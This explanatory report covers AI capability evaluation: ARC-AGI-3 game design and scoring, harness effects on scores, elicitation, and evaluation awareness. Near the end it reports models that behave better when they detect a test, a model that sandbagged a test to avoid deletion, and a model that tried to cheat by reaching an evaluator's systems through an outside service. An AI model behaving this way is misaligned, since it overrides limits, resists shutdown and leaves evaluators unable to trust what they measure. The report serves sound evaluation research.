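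The ratings have other uses as well. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar scales to pick a small subset of test items, which makes evaluation cheaper.

### How one weak ability can sink a task

Most tasks need several abilities at once, so a prediction depends on how the abilities combine. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare averaging, where strengths make up for weaknesses, with a weakest-link rule, where the largest shortfall decides the result. They settle on a rule in between. Leaving out a constant, it is equivalent to:

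p = 1 / (1 + average of e^(−(a − d)))

The average covers every ability that the task requires. With only one ability, the formula is the same as the earlier curve.

Suppose a job requires level 3 in knowledge, planning and noticing one's own mistakes. A system has levels 6, 6 and 1, so it exceeds the first two demands by 3 and misses the third by 2. Averaging these differences before applying the curve predicts 79% success, using only the shortfall predicts 12%, and the intermediate rule predicts 29%. Raising both strong abilities from 6 to 9 leaves the intermediate rule's prediction at 29%, but raising the weak one from 1 to 3 increases it to 73%.

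Prunty and colleagues chose the rule by simulating 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checking how well their method recovered those abilities. They used the same assumptions to create the data and to analyse it. The simulation therefore shows that the method can recover abilities if the rule is right, but not that real tasks follow the rule.

### Matching systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues then applied the method to work, in a study published in August 2026. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate about 19,500 benchmark items on their own list of 18 abilities. The two models' ratings did not agree on two of the abilities, one of which was remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped those two. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because items that demanded one ability often demanded certain others too.

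The six systems profiled, from Google and OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, working out how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. On items that required keeping track of out-of-sight objects, they were right only 46% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of the other five in planning.

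To find out what jobs require, the researchers used answers from 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities the robot would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its ability levels, on a logarithmic scale, weighted by these points.

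Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little. The employees had given most activities similar weights, with knowledge, planning, memory and language near the top. The profiles therefore added little to an overall ranking for choosing among these six systems, but they were more informative about which activities suit current AI. When the researchers combined suitability with each activity's importance, research, administration and data analysis ranked as the best candidates for AI.

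The suitability score is an average, so it can hide a low level in one ability. In the earlier example, the system with levels 6, 6 and 1 would average 4.3 with equal weights and score higher than a system with level 4 in everything. Yet the intermediate rule gives the first system a 29% chance of success on the job and the second a 73% chance. Users can choose a stricter way of averaging, but the employees' points would still measure only how important an ability is, not what level the job requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore offer the scores as a way to choose systems for a trial, not as probabilities of success.

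The employees also rarely picked abilities that people use without noticing, such as spatial reasoning and keeping track of hidden objects, so the result, as with professional exams, leaves out some of the abilities in which AI systems are weakest. Rating actual work tasks with rubrics would reduce this problem, but the ratings would still describe how a person does the work. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often write code by matching patterns. If they are right, a system with a low planning score might still program well, and only comparing the score with the system's results on the job would reveal the error.

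## Building tasks the system has not met before

A system can do well on familiar work by reusing methods it learned in training. To measure how well it learns, an evaluator needs novel tasks, for which training supplied neither the answer nor a ready-made method. Whether a task is novel also depends on what the test-taker has seen before. The rules of an obscure card game may be new to almost everyone but familiar to a model trained on them.

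Evaluators seldom know everything in a model's training data, so they design tasks that should be unlike anything in it and then look for ways the design could have failed. ARC Prize did this on a large scale for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The best models could hardly play the games in March 2026 but had fully solved them by November.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

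Chollet released the first set of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver typically sees three examples of it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. Language models improved from 0% (GPT-3, 2020) to only 5% (GPT-4o, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to figures from Chollet quoted by Willison (2024).

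ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but its rules combine several steps. A puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems stayed in single digits. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model can invent, solve and check millions of puzzles for its own training, after which few private puzzles would require much adaptation. The paper's direct evidence is Gemini 3's use of the ARC colour code.

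ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The instructions state that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. A model told to escape from a maze could apply a standard search method at once. Without that instruction, it first has to discover that it is in a maze and that leaving it wins the game.

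Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers wanted every game to have several mechanics, as in a maze that also has guards and moving patrols, and they rejected games that only made one idea bigger or harder.

### Limiting what a player needs to know

A game is a fair test of learning only if every player starts with the knowledge it requires. The designers allowed only core knowledge, the basic ideas about the world that children usually have by the age of four. These include the ideas that objects persist when hidden and that some things act on purpose, along with simple geometry, such as inside and outside, and intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures such as keys, and they don't use green to mean "go". ARC Prize also keeps the games' informal names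 secret, because a name could reveal the goal.

These limits remove most of the advantage of having read widely, but players can still benefit from experience with other games. For example, the public game ls20 gives the player three lives on a level, a convention from arcade games that both the human testers and the language models probably knew.

### Measuring how different two games are

An old game with new artwork would not be novel, so ARC Prize compared games by the programs that solve them. Games with the same rules can share code, so the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

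This threshold is very lenient. Suppose the shortest solutions to two games are 200 and 300 lines long. Half of their combined length is 250 lines, but no 250-line program could solve both games, because it would then be a shorter solution to the second one. If L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the shortest separate solutions, and J is the length of the shortest program that solves both games, then:

J ≥ max(L₁, L₂) ≥ (L₁ + L₂) / 2

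J can equal half the total only when the two solutions are the same length and a single program of that length solves both games. Two 200-line solutions with 150 lines in common would take about 250 lines together, a saving of 37.5%, so the games would pass even though they share three quarters of their logic. The test may catch somewhat more pairs in practice, because programmers rarely find the shortest possible solution, but a threshold of 20 or 25% would be much stricter.

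The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games. Writing a solution for every published game would be impractical, so this part of the novelty depends mainly on their judgement.

### Ruling out lucky wins

A player who understands nothing could still win by pressing buttons at random. ARC Prize had a program play randomly for up to 50,000 steps to check that no level could be won by accident, then for a million steps to check every level after the tutorial. It also mapped the states a player can reach and the moves between them, which bounds the chance that random play wins. ARC Prize accepted at most one random win in 10,000 tries.

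The map can establish a limit that the random runs can't. At 100 steps per try, a million steps make 10,000 tries. If random play never beats a level in those tries, its true win rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The designers tolerate more luck in tutorial levels. Random play wins the first level of ls20 one time in 355, but that level counts for only 1/28 of the game's score.

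A more methodical search can succeed where random play fails. A small neural network won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 by learning which actions change the picture and concentrating on those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, mostly by trying a great many actions. Such a system scores much lower when the score depends on how many actions it needs, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3 counts actions.

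### Keeping the scored games apart

Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. Commercial models play the semi-private games over the internet, and ARC Prize requires the companies to keep no data from the test. The fully private games are for the annual contest. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

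Scores on the public games soon became uninformative. ARC Prize itself released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Claude models with a purpose-built harness scored about 99%. The best verified score they could cite on the semi-private games was 7.78%. The two results come from different models, harnesses and games, so exposure to the public games may not explain the whole gap.

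ARC Prize monitors the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores for signs that the semi-private games have leaked. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description. An unusual gap will be hard to recognize until ARC Prize settles which gap to expect. The best models now likely score so close to 100% on both sets that the gap would be small anyway.

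### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a level compares the agent's actions with a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the median number among the people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, h is the larger of the two middle numbers. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human median gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

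The game score is an average in which each level's weight is its number, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. For a game with five levels, the calculation might look like this:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
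| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total (weights add up to 15) | | | | 5.5 |

The agent scores 5.5/15, or 37%, although it finished four of the five levels. Even with perfect efficiency, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, because a separate cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the plain average of all the game scores.

The formula printed in the paper probably contains a mistake. It squares 1.15, which would allow a level score of up to 1.3225, or 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives it as 1.15. The intended formula is therefore probably min(1.15, (h/a)²). For example, an agent that is far more efficient than the baseline on levels 1 to 4 but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 5 would score 85% with a level maximum of 115%, and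 96.5% with a level maximum of 132%.

In April 2026, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for each level above 100% so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. It also changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median, partly because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. With the higher maximum, very efficient play on some levels can make up for slower play on others. An agent that gets the maximum on levels 1 to 4 could take about 19% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100% overall. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* interprets 100% as matching the median person on every level, which is therefore not quite right.

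To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that took six times as many actions would earn less than 3% of the credit for that level. But stopping the agent prevents it from reaching later levels. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions to understand level 1 of a five-level game, where people need 10, and then matches people on the other four levels. It would score about 94% without the limit and 0 with it. The limit could therefore hide the ability of a system that is slow to understand a game but then plays it well.

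### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two people, out of a panel of about ten, completed every level the first time they saw it. Members of the public tested 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, and designers revised the games that failed. This rule ensures that every game can be solved, so impossible games can't explain why a model fails everything. It also guarantees that "humans solve 100%" is true of the final set, because a game without two solvers could not enter it.

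The claim describes the panels' combined results, and most individual attempts failed. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. A game that few people could solve can also pass testing by a small panel. If one person in ten could solve it, at least two of ten testers would succeed about 26% of the time.

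OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%, even though people can "solve 100%" of the games. The average can be this low because slow finishers lose points and people who fail a level score zero on it. Suppose five of ten people finish a level, in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 actions. With a baseline of 20 actions, they score 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, an average of 80%. Including the five who failed lowers the average to 40%.

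The online post *momom2's shortform* calls the comparison between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. The criticism of the slogan is fair, because the slogan compares the combined successes of many people with one model's efficiency score. A better comparison is between the average tester's 48% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the same public games under ARC Prize's settings. By that measure, people were still well ahead in July 2026, but they scored less than four times as high as the model.

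The human figures may also understate what people can do. The median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, although testers could play for at least 20. They earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to give up on a hard game and try another.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, both with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Models took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

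ARC-AGI-3 still distinguishes among weaker models. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. All but two of the models in ARC Prize's results score either below 11% or above 70% on ARC-AGI-3's games.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the designers predicted before the launch that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI. They thought even a system that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. ARC Prize now sees an almost binary pattern in leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. That would help explain why so few models have middling scores.

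Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn these games from less experience than the typical successful tester. It is weaker evidence that Astra is more efficient overall, because the score does not count computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester before bonuses. Some testers may also have explored more than they needed to, because their pay depended on winning and not on saving actions, though a few replayed levels to improve their efficiency.

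ARC Prize declines to call this proof of AGI because the games have fixed rules, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each game has a definite way to win. A person starting a new job, by contrast, has to cope with vague or changing goals and with colleagues whose reactions are hard to predict. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

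### Other sources of novel tasks

ARC Prize set up a game studio to make its 135 games, which few evaluators could afford. One alternative is to generate games automatically. AI GameStore, a 2026 project, uses language models to produce new versions of popular games from app stores, and people help refine them. A steady supply of new games would let evaluators retire a game once developers have seen it. But a language model may draw its ideas from the same texts as the model under test, so its games could be less novel than they look. ARC Prize's designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one, and automatic generation helps most with the programming. Evaluators would still need to check that each game is not too similar to others, is hard to win by luck and can be solved by people.

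AutumnBench tests what a system has learned about a small simulated world. The system first explores the world without a goal or reward. It then takes a separate test, in which it might have to predict a hidden part of the scene, reach a stated goal, or notice that a rule has changed. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can win without understanding every rule, as long as the ones it misses don't affect the route to victory. AutumnBench can reveal such gaps in understanding. However, each test comes with instructions, so AutumnBench doesn't measure whether the system can work out a goal for itself.

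Evaluators can also use commercial games released after a model's training. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Such games are complex and cost little to use, and many people play them, so human comparisons are easier to find. But this game is a sequel, and the model had probably read a great deal about the original. It may therefore have had little new to learn, even though the release date is good evidence that it had not studied the sequel. One recorded win also doesn't show how often the model would lose.

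These methods test different parts of learning, so an evaluator can use AutumnBench or a newly released game to check whether a model's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a general ability to learn or only from practice with ARC-like games.

### Whether a public format uses up the novelty

Critics can object that private games are no longer truly novel once everyone knows what kind of game to expect. By September 2026, developers had been able to use 25 public examples and a free software toolkit for about five months. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them. The model would then start each private game already trained to try every key once, treat the first level as a lesson, and check for a counter that might be running out.

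ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and excludes systems built specially for the games from its official leaderboard. It accepts commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that such companies need their models to work on many other tasks. But a large company can afford to train on look-alike games too, and ARC Prize can't inspect the company's training data.

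Entries to the 2026 contest show how much a builder can achieve by preparing for the format. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics processor and no internet access. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but the agent's procedure suits this kind of game well. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short runs of actions, then keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored only 5.81% in ARC Prize's own tests in October. The models differ, so preparation may account for only part of the gap.

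There is also evidence that preparation doesn't transfer to every new game. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model stayed at 0% on another game. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, so a harness built around a few public games could fail on many of the private ones. Training on thousands of varied games would be much broader preparation, and this experiment didn't test how well that would transfer.

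The objection therefore limits what a high score shows, but the score is still useful. A model that has practised the format still has to discover the rules and goal of each private game, so a high score shows that it can learn new games of a familiar kind, but not that it can cope with a new kind of task. The human baseline has a milder form of the same problem, because the testers tried about nine games in a session and had practised the format by the end.

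Replacing the format restores the novelty, but evaluators would have to do it often. ARC Prize aims to release a new version about once a year, and the best models needed only about half that time to solve the last one. An evaluator could instead keep a format secret and use it once on each new model. But outsiders could not check the test for faults, and a developer that kept records of one model's session could prepare its next model for the next session.

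## Deciding what memory, tools and instructions the system gets

Even on a new task, a score depends on both the model and its test conditions. The harness controls what the model remembers from one step to the next, which tools it can use and what instructions it receives. People taking an exam can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but evaluators have to decide whether a language model can. On ARC-AGI-3, that decision could triple a score.

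### What the model remembers between moves

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before it replies. ARC Prize's standard harness kept the model's replies but discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model could remember a plan only by copying it into a reply. The instructions, printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. One picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures.

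OpenAI read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts after the model scored badly. Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Much of the trouble came from the harness, which made Sol work out the game again on every move, though the result looked like poor reasoning.

OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so on move 50 the model can still read what it concluded on move 49. Compaction summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting its beginning. If the model learned on the first level that a certain tile opens a door, the summary can preserve that fact after the original moves are removed. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote only a sixth as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read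 and produce.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other, called the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's reasoning and used compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
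|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Astra did better with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the standard harness and the maximum reasoning effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort.

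In the table, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. A model without private reasoning has to do any thinking in its reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the private reasoning and be lost. That would explain the odd result, but an evaluator would have to read the replies to confirm it.

The gap between harnesses remained in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's results table lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's own context features. If so, Fable leads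 Astra by about nine points on the standard harness but trails by about two when each model runs with a setup adapted to it.

### Tools and hand-built strategies

Retained reasoning and compaction help with many kinds of long task. But a harness can also contain ideas specific to one test, and then a high score partly reflects the skill of the people who built the harness.

The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game (a variant of TR87) but left it at 0% on another (BP35). Faisal describes a similar design that won a contest prize in June. It turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model writes and runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats.

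ARC Prize concluded that the text format doesn't prevent models from solving the games, and that engineered harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. The TR87 result supports the first conclusion for that game, since the model solved it through the same interface once it had a suitable strategy. One pair of games isn't enough evidence for the second conclusion. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to understand BP35, or it may have needed a different kind of help than this harness provided.

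A model can also build its own tools. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote a different set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added combat rules and patrol movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. The model deserves more of the credit for this than it would for using a hand-built strategy. But the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

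Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the developers' open-source agent harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The developers probably used the public games, because ARC Prize keeps the others private, whereas the 30.16% comes from the semi-private games. The difference may therefore be due partly to the harness and partly to easier or more familiar games. It also matters how much the developers adjusted a general product for this test.

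### Testing the model or the product

ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to come from a minimal interface, with the same instructions for every model and no added tools. A common interface makes models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see. ARC Prize also argued that a general intelligence should not need outside help designed for each new task. People at its testing centre solved games without tools or advice on strategy. If a technique is general enough, developers will eventually build it into their models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method.

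OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction and sells them that way. A test without those features measures a system that few customers use. A common interface can also favour some models, because a model that has learned to write full notes in its replies loses less when the harness discards its private reasoning.

OpenAI has the better argument about memory. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI the same procedure as far as possible, and people remember their thoughts between moves. Letting the model keep its reasoning therefore makes its conditions more like a person's, while giving it a code interpreter makes them less so. The standard harness is still useful because deciding what to write down is part of working on a long task. Astra scored 62.7% on it and Sol scored 7.8%, which suggests a large improvement in that skill, in playing the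 games, or in both.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet on what help a system should be allowed. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use. Using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", he said, but he can accept that if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. The comparison in the headline is also flawed because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.

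In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to publish labeled results from both harnesses. Readers can then see how models compare under one minimal interface and how each performs with the features its developer designed for it.

The labels were soon omitted. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The fair comparison was between 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake.

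The right test conditions depend on the claim being made. A company choosing software should test the product with the settings it will use. Someone studying how models differ can learn more from both harnesses than from either alone. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on a dangerous ability needs the strongest setup a determined user could put together, including strategies written by experts. A person misusing a model can use such strategies, even though ARC Prize has good reason to exclude them from a measure of general intelligence.

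### A procedure for choosing the conditions

Elicitation means trying to get a system to perform as well as it can. With an unfamiliar system, it usually begins with practice tasks that don't count towards the score. Some should be so easy that failing them would suggest a problem with the harness. For example, an evaluator could give the model the rules of a simple game and check that it can make a legal move, remember the rules and finish a level.

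Reading the logs can reveal faults that don't show in the score. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* explains that the harness accepts ordinary text containing the name of an available action, or a structured reply containing exactly one action. To click on a cell, the model also has to give two coordinates between 0 and 63. An evaluator should check that a reply such as "ACTION3 hit a wall, so I'll try ACTION1" produces ACTION1. The evaluator should also check for unanswered requests, because ARC Prize sees more unresolved timeouts at high reasoning levels, and counting those as wrong answers would make extra reasoning look harmful.

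Sometimes the task itself is broken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no one could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Anyone who looked only at the score would have seen that the model failed the task, but not what it did.

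After fixing such faults, the evaluator varies the settings. For instance, separating the effects of retained reasoning and compaction takes four runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The evaluator also varies the wording of the instructions, since a single sentence about accepted code greatly increased cheating in Vaid's experiments.

Trying many settings on the scored tasks and keeping the best result would inflate the score. If a system has an even chance of winning each of 55 games and the settings make no difference, the best of six independent runs will still score between 58 and 59% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the settings on practice tasks and fix them before the scored run, or publish every run. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six single runs with the adapter, which averaged 98.3%. The 1.6-point difference hardly matters for Astra,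 but it could decide a close contest.

TNW reports that OpenAI also changed five published scores after Astra's launch, some of them for competitors' models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation: model versions, harnesses and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

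The way an evaluator equalizes budgets can change which system wins. Suppose system A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while system B costs $4 and succeeds 70% of the time. B wins if each gets one attempt. If each gets $4, A has four attempts and would succeed at least once 87% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent and someone can recognize a correct answer. Repeated attempts are often far from independent, as METR found with GPT-5, so A's advantage would be smaller. An evaluator can limit attempts, tokens, money or time, and should choose whichever will be scarce in actual use.

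Even a published limit needs checking against the results. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in its table cost more.

The report should then give the range of scores along with the settings and costs. Astra scored 17.5 to 62.7% with the standard harness and 96.7 to 99.9% with the adapter. These ranges show that the result depends heavily on memory and, with good memory, very little on reasoning effort, which a reader couldn't learn from the 99.9% figure alone.

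### Systems that recognize a test

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested, even when the instructions don't mention a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. This figure alone doesn't show that the model can detect tests, because it might consider the possibility just as often in its ordinary work.

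A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Searching a model's written reasoning for words such as "test" would therefore miss most of these cases.

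Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other results for test awareness.

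*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly, using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that called the task "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size.

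In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it the test's correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

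The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The large effect peralice found came from adding one line, which also described what the benchmark measured. The line may have worked by revealing the benchmark's purpose, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

These experiments concern how models choose to behave. In tests of ability, the worry is that a system will sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers internally and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

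A genuine success still shows ability, because a system can't solve a problem by pretending to. But the system may try harder in a test than at work, so the success doesn't show how well it usually performs. A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system has a 50% chance of having some ability, and would pass a task 95% of the time if it did. After one failure, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 5%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a capable system would deliberately fail the whole test. The probability is then about 19% after one failure and still about 17% after ten. More trials can rule out bad luck but not a consistent decision to fail, which most weakens upper bounds on ability because they are based on failures.

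Evaluators can try to make a test look like ordinary work. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic settings of possible model use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model. In these replays, unlike in traditional evaluations, the model suspected a test about as often as models do in actual use. Replaying works well for tasks that users already bring, but an unfamiliar puzzle game will look like a test however carefully the evaluator presents it.

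For such tasks, an evaluator can vary the stated purpose instead. The instructions could present the same games as practice, as a public comparison between models, or as the basis for deciding whether to release the system. If the scores differ, the lowest ones probably understate what the system can do. Similar scores make deliberate failure less likely, although a system that hid its ability in all three cases would also produce them.

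## Ruling out other explanations of a success

A high score under fair conditions shows that a system can do the tasks in a test, but not how it does them. The system may have the ability the evaluator wants to measure, or it may rely on a pattern peculiar to the test. Psychologists have long faced this problem with animals and infants, who can't explain what they are doing.

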